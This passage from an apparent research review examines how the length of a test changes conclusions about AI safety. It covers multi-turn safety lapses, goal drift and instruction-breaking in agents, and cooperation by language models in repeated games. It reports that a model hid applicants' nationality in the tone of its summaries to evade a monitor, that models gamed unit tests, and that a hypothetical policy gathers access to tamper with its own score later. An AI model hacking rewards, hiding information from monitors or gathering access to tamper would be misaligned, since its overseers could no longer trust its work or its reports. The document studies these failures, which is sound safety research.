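A longer run made no difference to objective drift, which may be partly because this kind of failure can happen quickly. In one four-turn run, an agent assigned to recommend low-cost headsets switched to a premium brand on the first turn. In 8 of the 13 objective-drift failures that Jia and colleagues analysed from the main test, the unsafe conduct began within two turns. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 8 of 14 long-horizon instability failures also began that early.

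The overall rise of 6 points is modest, since a constant hazard rate that produced 43.3% after four turns would produce about 76% after ten. Some runs ended before the limit, which reduced the number of extra turns, and the risk probably varied between scenarios, as it did in BLINDSPOT.

Chance also affected the comparison. The significance level that Jia and colleagues report, 0.035, implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe with the higher limit and 6 went from unsafe to safe. Scenarios could become safe because the ten-turn runs were separate from the four-turn runs, and the simulated user's messages varied between them. If the longer runs had continued the shorter ones, a violation in the first four turns would have counted in both. The labels are also uncertain, since human reviewers agreed with the automated judge only 78% of the time. The result for long-horizon instability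 is more consistent, with six scenarios becoming unsafe and none becoming safe, but it comes from only 35 scenarios. The figures pool five models, so we can't tell from them whether any two models changed places in the ranking.

### When a safe first answer does not last

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. BLINDSPOT measured a related problem, how often an agent refused a forbidden request and later carried it out. Among runs in which the agent had refused, this happened in 27% for GPT-4o, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

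Models that look safer at first can have safeguards that fail more often as a conversation continues. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 medical conversations. In each one, a user describes a serious condition, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for guidance on medication. The user then asks two follow-up questions about the same plan. Every model received the same questions, and an answer counted as unsafe if it would help the user carry out the plan.

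| Model | Unsafe first answer | Later unsafe answer, if the first was safe | Any unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% | about 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% | about 81% |

Gemini ranks as the safer of the two in a one-turn test but the less safe in a three-turn test. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, four changed order between the first two columns. Such a change may not reverse the order in the total, because a model with a bad first-turn rate can be too far behind to catch up in later turns.

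Across all eight models combined, the hazard rate rises and then falls. The first answer was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations. When the first answer was fully safe, the second was unsafe 53.7% of the time. Among conversations that still had no unsafe answer, only 16.6% had one on the third turn. The questions differed between turns, so the jump on the second turn may have come from a harder question rather than a longer conversation. An evaluator could check by starting a new conversation with the same follow-up question and stated plan.

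The share of unsafe answers fell from 63.0% on the second turn to 53.1% on the third, partly because 495 conversations returned to safe answers. A test that scores only the last answer would therefore make the models look safer after three turns than after two. This would be misleading because the users in those 495 conversations had already received unsafe advice.

### Drift from an assigned goal

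An agent may also move away from its instructions over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profit first until the fund met a target. The researchers then scored how well the agent returned to its main goal over the next ten steps.

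The agents drifted more when the profit phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, showed almost no drift even after 64. The agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy new ones that conflicted with the goal.

To test whether the amount of text caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case. But it increased with length when they kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text. They took this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, so an agent that has pursued profit for 64 steps would have a longer pattern to copy.

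Newer models resist drift better when they start from scratch. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation, with messages that pressed the agents to abandon their goal. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the assigned goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A fresh 30-step test would therefore pass some models that fail within ten steps when they take over a run that has already drifted.

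GPT-5 mini was much less steady in a test of coding agents. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 programming requests in random order, with a standing instruction. In one condition, the instruction favoured speed over a security check, and comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it broke it in all ten runs. Because the order was random, harder requests at the end cannot explain the rise. But the arguments accumulated during each run, so the agent faced more pressure as well as more steps.

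In this case, drifting made the code more secure. The study measured disobedience, which is not always harmful, and the agents drifted little when the instruction favoured security. A short test would still have misled readers about whether GPT-5 mini keeps to its instructions.

The same experiments show how a violation rate per step can mislead. With Grok Code Fast 1, one run out of ten broke the instruction at every step and the other nine never did. The violation rate was therefore 10% at each step, and the share of runs with any violation was also 10% after 12 steps. If violations at different steps had been independent, that share would have reached 72%.

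Drift does not always grow with length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and compared its answer with the one it gave after filler text of the same length. After the real sessions, many models stopped answering in their usual neutral manner and stated personal preferences. In one session of 9,643 steps, the change was already present at the earliest point measured and persisted without growing steadily.

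*ContextEcho* measured the model's manner, such as whether it named a favourite programming language, rather than whether it broke safety rules. The contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, far shorter than a whole session, so the model did not necessarily have more to read in a later copy. Still, the results suggest that a medium-length test can detect some kinds of drift as well as a very long one.

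### Do longer tests only add exposure?

If hazard rates were constant, an evaluator could estimate the rate per turn from short tests and calculate the result for a test of any length. Long tests would then cost more without providing new information. BLINDSPOT gives this view some support, because its one-turn ranking still holds over the full run.

However, the calculation can overestimate or underestimate how often unsafe conduct occurs. Applied to GPT-4o's first-turn rate in BLINDSPOT, it predicts unsafe conduct in about 53% of runs of average length, but the actual figure was 22%. Applied to GPT-5 mini's first programming request, it predicts that the agent will never break its instruction. Some hazards also change because the opportunity for unsafe conduct arises only later in a run, as with the refund requests in the vending simulations.

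Models can differ in when they fail as well as how often. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models 20 chances to take a small reward at once instead of waiting for one twice as large. Over 84,540 runs, some models had a nearly flat hazard rate, some gave in mostly at the start, and others had two peaks. The test measured consistency, not safety, but hazard rates with such different shapes could reverse a ranking if they appeared in safety tests.

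To show a true reversal, an evaluator needs to know the turn of the first violation in every run, or the last turn observed if there was none. The models must face the same scenarios, and enough runs must continue past the suspected crossover point. For Models A and B, 100 runs of each model, with 50 turns per run, would be enough. The evaluator could expect about 10 failures from A and none from B by turn 10, and about 40 from A and 60 from B by turn 50. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap.

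Runs that end early need care. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which tests a safety training method on conversations of up to ten turns, uses a standard technique called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If $n_i$ runs are still going and safe just before turn $i$, and $d_i$ of them fail on that turn, the estimated chance of staying safe through turn $t$ is

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

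Suppose 10 runs out of 100 fail on the first turn, 40 finish safely, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail on the second. Counting failures gives a rate of 20%. The estimator gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28%, because only 50 runs faced the second turn. It assumes the finished runs would have faced the same risk had they continued. That may be wrong if an agent finished early because it firmly refused.

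A proportional-hazards model, a common choice for this kind of data, cannot show a reversal because it assumes that one group's hazard rate is a fixed multiple of another's throughout. If the groups are two AI models, the same one is riskier at every length under that assumption. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of when language models become inconsistent under adversarial questioning, found that the assumption fails for some of the factors it examined, particularly shifts in meaning during the conversation. Their effect on the hazard rate varied from turn to turn.

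Even a clear reversal would not show that length caused it. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask the same critical question early in some runs and late in others, with neutral filler before the question in some of the late runs. If violations increase even after filler, length itself contributes. If they increase only after a history of pressure or earlier violations, a short test that starts from such a history may find the same problem with much less computation.

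## Repeated games: cooperation when the last round is known

The length of a run can affect behaviour early on if the policy knows when the run will end. The simulated robot that dived at its time limit acted alone. When two policies interact, announcing the last round in advance can undo cooperation that would have benefited both.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

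### Playing against a copycat

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over $n$ rounds, a policy that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or $n+4$ in total. A policy that always cooperates earns $3n$.

| Rounds | Always defect | Always cooperate | Defect in the last round only |
|---|---|---|---|
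| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 | 32 |

Constant defection beats constant cooperation in a one-round test, ties with it at two rounds and loses to it at three or more. One long run would be enough to find this crossover point, but not the scores in the last column for shorter games. A policy that defects only in the last round has 15 points after five rounds of a ten-round game, but 17 at the end of a game announced as five rounds.

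### How a known end undoes cooperation

Tit-for-tat does not anticipate the last round, but a rational partner would. Backward induction works out what follows by starting at the end, here of a ten-round game:

1. In round 10, nothing the players do can affect a later round, so both defect.
2. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring defection whatever they do now. Cooperating in round 9 therefore earns no reward later, and both defect.
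3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

Two perfectly rational players, each certain that the other is rational, earn 10 points each instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating. The same argument holds for 1,000 rounds. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes keeping this unravelling from starting by using a deposit to punish a player who defects.

The argument also breaks down if the players are unsure about each other. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability $p$, cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after, and otherwise always defects. Over $H$ rounds, a player using grim trigger earns $3H$ against the first kind of partner and $H-1$ against the second. Always defecting earns $H+4$ and $H$. Grim trigger has the higher expected score when

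$$p > \frac{1}{2H-3}.$$

To cooperate in a four-round game, a player has to believe that the chance of having a cooperative partner is above 20%, but in a ten-round game 6% is enough. Longer games can therefore encourage cooperation even when everyone knows when they end.

Unravelling also requires players who can treat the last round differently. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who must follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round, so they cannot cooperate less at the end without also cooperating less earlier. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation is then stable in any game of three rounds or more. A policy that ignores the round number might behave this way.

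### When the end is uncertain

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. Against grim trigger, a policy that cooperates throughout expects to earn $3/(1-\delta)$. A policy that defects earns 5 at once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

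At $\delta = 0.5$ the game lasts two rounds on average, and two players can sustain cooperation. But if rational players know the game will last exactly two rounds, they defect in both.

The threshold is higher against tit-for-tat, because a player can defect once, accept a 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gains from this unless $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Even a high $\delta$ does not guarantee cooperation, because if both players always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

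### What people do

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the theory on 390 students, whose pay depended on their points. Some played games of exactly one, two or four rounds. Others rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether to continue. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so these games averaged one, two or four rounds. The table compares games of exactly four rounds with games that averaged four, leaving out each student's first three games, when much of the learning took place.

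| Round | Cooperation, exactly four rounds | Cooperation, 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

In the known last round, students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games (10.3%). Cooperation already differed in round 1 between students who knew which round would be last and students who did not, though both groups could expect four rounds on average. Knowing the end therefore changed behaviour well before the last round.

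Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, which put the threshold for $\delta$ at 0.54 and 0.45. When the chance of another round was 0.5, both students cooperated in 3.2% of rounds with the first set and 18.8% with the second. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), participants played between 23 and 77 games each. Cooperation fell to low levels as they gained experience in games where theory ruled out sustained cooperation.

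People rarely follow backward induction back to round 1. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. With practice, people settled on cooperating until a chosen round, as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. The best reply to someone who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so people gradually started defecting earlier as they played more games.

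In eight-round games with favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% and was not falling by the 30th game, while last-round cooperation dropped. Average cooperation across all rounds rose at first and later declined, so a study with few games and one with many could reach opposite conclusions about the effect of experience. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week, and the roughly 40% of participants who never defected first sustained it.

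Longer games seem to produce more cooperation mainly because the extra rounds make cooperation more valuable, rather than because people struggle to reason back through them. Embrey and colleagues compared a four-round game with an eight-round game that had harsher payoffs, so that both required the same confidence in the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games.

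### Language models in the last round

Some language models start defecting in the announced last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a range of games. The prompts gave the current round number and the total number of rounds. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated in ten-round games, averaged over several games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

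| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are almost level in round 9 and 57 points apart in round 10. An evaluator who stopped the game after nine rounds would miss the difference. But if the game had been announced as nine rounds, Gemini would probably have defected in the ninth.

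All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, with one run per combination. None of these programs takes the last round into account, so the unravelling doesn't start. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns the highest possible score, so Gemini's late switch isn't evidence that it failed to reason back to round 1.

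The slower decline before round 10 is probably due to opponents that defect often. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. In the last round it still cooperated 57% of the time, far above the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives as typical for people. Affonso suggests that its training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but adds that the model may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

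### A stated length against stated odds

Affonso's games all had an announced end, so they cannot show what the same models would do without one. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models, using the payoffs with the 0.54 threshold. The prompt cast each model as a student at the same university and stated either the number of rounds or the chance of another round.

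| Player | "One round" | "No chance of another round" | Exactly four rounds | 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Dal Bó's experiment | 10.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| Six models, average | 16.2% | 33.3% | 24.0% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
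| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The first two columns describe the same one-round game in different words, yet the models cooperated twice as often with the second wording. That 17-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap between a fixed length of four rounds and an uncertain one. The models' average in the last two columns is therefore no evidence that an uncertain future made them more cooperative, although it looks much like the human result. The two Claude models account for the whole 14-point rise, and GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models in the study cooperated less when the end was uncertain.

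Models also differ in how they respond to the chance that a game will end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments in which this chance was 10%, 25% or 75% after each round. A Gemini model turned to defection as the game became more likely to end, while an OpenAI model kept cooperating. At 75%, 146 of 148 labelled explanations from Gemini took the horizon into account, compared with 3 of 10 from the OpenAI model. In one explanation, the OpenAI model cited the 75% figure but chose to cooperate to build trust.

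Cooperation can last throughout a game when the players are not told when it will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% in 15-round games whose prompts gave the current round number but not the total. The paper's first version compared these rates with the theoretical prediction of no cooperation, which applies when players know which round is last. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the models had no known last round to reason backward from.

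### Are the models repeating a textbook?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and give the standard answer. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters to reduce this risk. The Gemini 3 models probably recognised the game anyway, since their written reasoning shifted from words such as "trust" to "defect" in round 10, although neither option was labelled "defect".

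Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models recall how to play a type of game instead of working out each round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024, on a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Each token contributed therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but makes the group as a whole 0.6 tokens richer.

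The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when the length was fixed. But it contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that the model responded to the kind of ending but not to its position in the game. Affonso's results suggest that even larger models may differ.

Textbooks also teach defection in the last round, so a model that defects there may only be repeating what it learned. Changing the payoffs would be more informative. In one of Affonso's variants, a lone defector earns 7 instead of 5, which raises the threshold for $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.67. If the prompt states a 60% chance of another round, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the original game but not in the variant. A model that has only learned to cooperate when the end is uncertain would play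 both games the same way.

A memorised habit still affects a model's behaviour wherever the model recognises the situation. But a real negotiation may not look like a prisoner's dilemma, and Affonso lists natural-language negotiation as untested.

### Predicting open-ended behaviour

A test with an announced end can make a policy look less cooperative than it would be in open-ended use. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round 10 is poor evidence of how it would behave in a partnership with no end date. Its earlier rounds are better evidence but still imperfect, because the students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated 12 points less even in round 1 when they knew the game's length.

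A policy gains nothing by cooperating in the last round, so cooperation there is stronger evidence of a lasting disposition than cooperation in earlier rounds, which may continue only while there is a prospect of meeting the same partner again. In real use, a fixed-term contract or a customer who is about to leave could lead the policy to behave as it does in the last round.

A test with a known last round can hide harmful cooperation. The price cartels in the vending simulations resemble a prisoner's dilemma, since each seller gains by undercutting the others. If the evaluator announces the final day, a cartel may break up even though it would have lasted in a market with no closing date.

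Hiding the length leaves the experimenter with no control over what players believe about the end, as Dal Bó points out. A model might guess that a game will last ten rounds because so many published ones do. Stating a chance of another round gives the evaluator more control. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), for example, uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 70% chance of another round, which is above the thresholds for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The evaluator should also run the same prompt with the chance set to zero. If a model cooperates just as often in that version, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, expecting another round doesn't explain its cooperation.

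## Reward hacking and resource gathering that pay off only later

Just as later rounds can make cooperation worthwhile in a repeated game, later reward can make it worthwhile for a policy to prepare for something its designer does not want. The preparation may look harmless, and a test that ends before the policy gets that reward may not reveal a problem.

Reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designer did not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms. A single-step hack takes one action, as when a chatbot flatters a user because human raters reward agreement. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the high return alone. A policy might first block a camera, which earns nothing, and then score points that the camera would have prevented. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each action can look reasonable by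 itself and an early action can spoil the evidence about later ones.

### How MONA trains a policy

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it as well as for its own. If blocking the camera leads to extra points ten steps later, training makes blocking more likely. MONA breaks this connection:

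1. The policy takes an action and receives the reward for that action alone, $r^I$.
2. An overseer, which may be a person, another model or a fixed formula, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This estimate is the approval, $r^A$. It must not depend on what actually happens later.
3. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the two for that action. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

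At step $t$, the two methods therefore favour the action with the highest expected value of

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary:}\quad & r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\\ \text{MONA:}\quad & r^I_t + r^A_t.\end{aligned}$$

Training optimises only the immediate reward, as if the discount factor were 0. The policy can still carry out long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that seem useful for the future, but only plans that make sense to the overseer. Blocking the camera earns approval only if the overseer thinks in advance that it is a good idea, so the method works even if nobody would notice the hack afterwards.

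Farquhar and colleagues proved that a policy trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for that action, for instance by making the action look more useful than it is.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model.

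In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had found a hack. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured return but led to worse results on good-quality hidden tests. Models trained with both methods tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

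The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

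The MONA model scored about 0.4, while the ordinary model scored nearly perfectly and almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. Switching nationalities in the test data greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but barely affected the MONA model's.

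To check that this hack took two steps, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the copy decided almost as well as the model being trained, so the slanted wording alone was enough. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to use the hints in its own summaries.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality in the tone, so the monitor was not the reason for the hiding. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

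The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the policy to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The measured reward is 1 for each box pushed into the hole, minus 0.01 per step. If the policy first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole. The true score counts the second box as −1, so this hack earns 2 by the measured reward and 0 by the true score, before the step penalty. Completing the hack always earns more measured reward than pushing in one box, because the second box's reward equals the penalty for 100 steps and an episode lasts at most 50.

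*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the published data of the original experiment, which used PPO. Policies from ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. Policies trained with MONA hacked in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. The last row of the table shows these rates converted into average scores, leaving out the step penalty.

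| Task | Ordinary, measured reward | Ordinary, intended task | MONA, measured reward | MONA, intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher | Worse on hidden tests | Lower | Better on hidden tests |
| Loans | Near the maximum of 1 | Relies on nationality | About 0.4 | Ignores nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | 1.91 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who saw only the measured reward would always prefer the ordinary policy. Running the same test for longer would not correct this, because the measured reward is wrong.

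### How far ahead is too far?

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Hacking became more common as this look-ahead grew. When they added random noise to the approval, the policy needed a longer look-ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some look-ahead lengths gave good performance without hacking.

Requiring two or three boxes to block the camera, instead of one, made the hack harder, so training could look further ahead before the policy learned to hack. The longest safe training horizon therefore depends on how many steps the hack takes, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

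Training with a short look-ahead could also remove a hack that the policy had already learned. When training began with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA taught it the intended behaviour about as quickly as it did when training from scratch.

The protection fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on a frozen model's decision after reading the summary. The summaries again contained hints about nationality, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

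### What MONA costs

A policy trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

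MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers saw this in some cases, though a penalty on long programs kept it from increasing the overall reward.

The method also needs a good overseer. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a calculation with the intended solution built in. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict which actions tended to lead to intended behaviour and which to hacking. The best run had no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since a policy that rarely achieves anything has little chance to hack. Heath's training runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

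A blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah drew other objections from readers. One asked whether the policy would learn actions that impress the overseer but do not work. The researchers replied that if an overseer wrongly approves a click while the policy is booking a restaurant table, the overseer would probably also approve the click that corrects it. Another reader wanted to see results on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being easy to hack. They agreed, but said they had tried more realistic tasks and had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

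### Why options and resources suit many goals

Blocking a camera helps only with a particular reward, but staying switched on or having money or computing power helps with many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems about which actions are best for most reward functions. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to every state.

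They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted return that any policy can get from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average $E_R$ runs over many possible reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the policy cannot change, and rescales the rest to a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has power 1/2. A state from which the policy can settle in the better of two places has power 2/3.

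The main argument works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other final state makes staying on best. If the policy can reach several other final states by staying on, more rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on than shutting down.

How strong the tendency is can depend on the discount factor. Suppose shutting down pays $L$ per step forever. Staying on pays $M$ for one step, after which the policy picks the best of nine permanent jobs, paying $B$ per step. If all the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on is better when

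$$(1-\gamma)M + \gamma B > L.$$

$M$ averages 0.5 and $B$ averages 0.9, so staying on is best with probability $0.5(1-\gamma) + 0.9\gamma$, or $0.5 + 0.4\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and staying on is best half the time. This rises to 86% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and approaches 90% as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for any discount factor $\gamma$, keeping options open tends to be best if one choice offers a full copy of everything the other offers. Strict symmetry of this kind is rare. Their broader theorem covers policies that maximise average reward over an endless run, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. These policies tend to end up where more final outcomes are available, and so tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's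 actual score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that policies with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Limits of the theorems

The theorems cover exactly optimal policies in problems with finitely many, fully visible states. Trained policies, such as those in the bricklayer study, are rarely exactly optimal. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for questions about AI safety.

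"Most reward functions" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally. Developers do not pick rewards at random, and they may deliberately pick one of the exceptions. A state with more power is also not always worth visiting. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one state gives access to three final states and another gives quicker access to two of the same three. The first has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there first is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

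*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument beyond optimal policies. The argument only requires that changing a system's goal redirects it to different outcomes. If more of the possible outcomes require the system to stay on, more of the possible goals will lead it to do so.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goals, since an agent with several goals will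 not sacrifice all the others to one.

### A test that ends before the payoff

Suppose an AI system does office work worth 1 point per step. At the start, it can either only work or also spend time collecting passwords and permissions, which reduces what it earns to 0.8 points per step. After 50 steps of collecting, it has enough access to alter its own score. It can then leave the access unused or add 30 points to its score once. The decision tree has three paths.

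| Steps 1 to 50 | From step 51 | Score after 50 | Score after 51 | Score after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only works | Works | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| Collects access | Works, leaves the access unused | 40 | 41 | 90 |
| Collects access | Adds 30 points, then works | 40 | 71 | 120 |

The tampering policy loses 10 points by collecting access and recovers them at step 51. In any test shorter than 51 steps, it takes exactly the same actions as the policy that collects access as a precaution and never misuses it, so repeating the test a thousand times would not separate them. The evaluator would need a longer run or other evidence, such as the system's written reasoning.

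A short test can still reveal that a policy is collecting access, which may be reason enough to investigate. But the tampering policy scores lower on that test than the policy that only does the assigned task, so an evaluator who looks only at scores may dismiss the tampering policy as less capable.

The late starter in the first section was also behind until it made up its early losses, but that test only had to measure reward. Here the evaluator wants to know what the preparation is for. If the tampering brought in a few points per step instead of 30 at once, an evaluator watching the actions could spot it as soon as it began, before the policy had made up its losses.

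### A short training horizon and a short test

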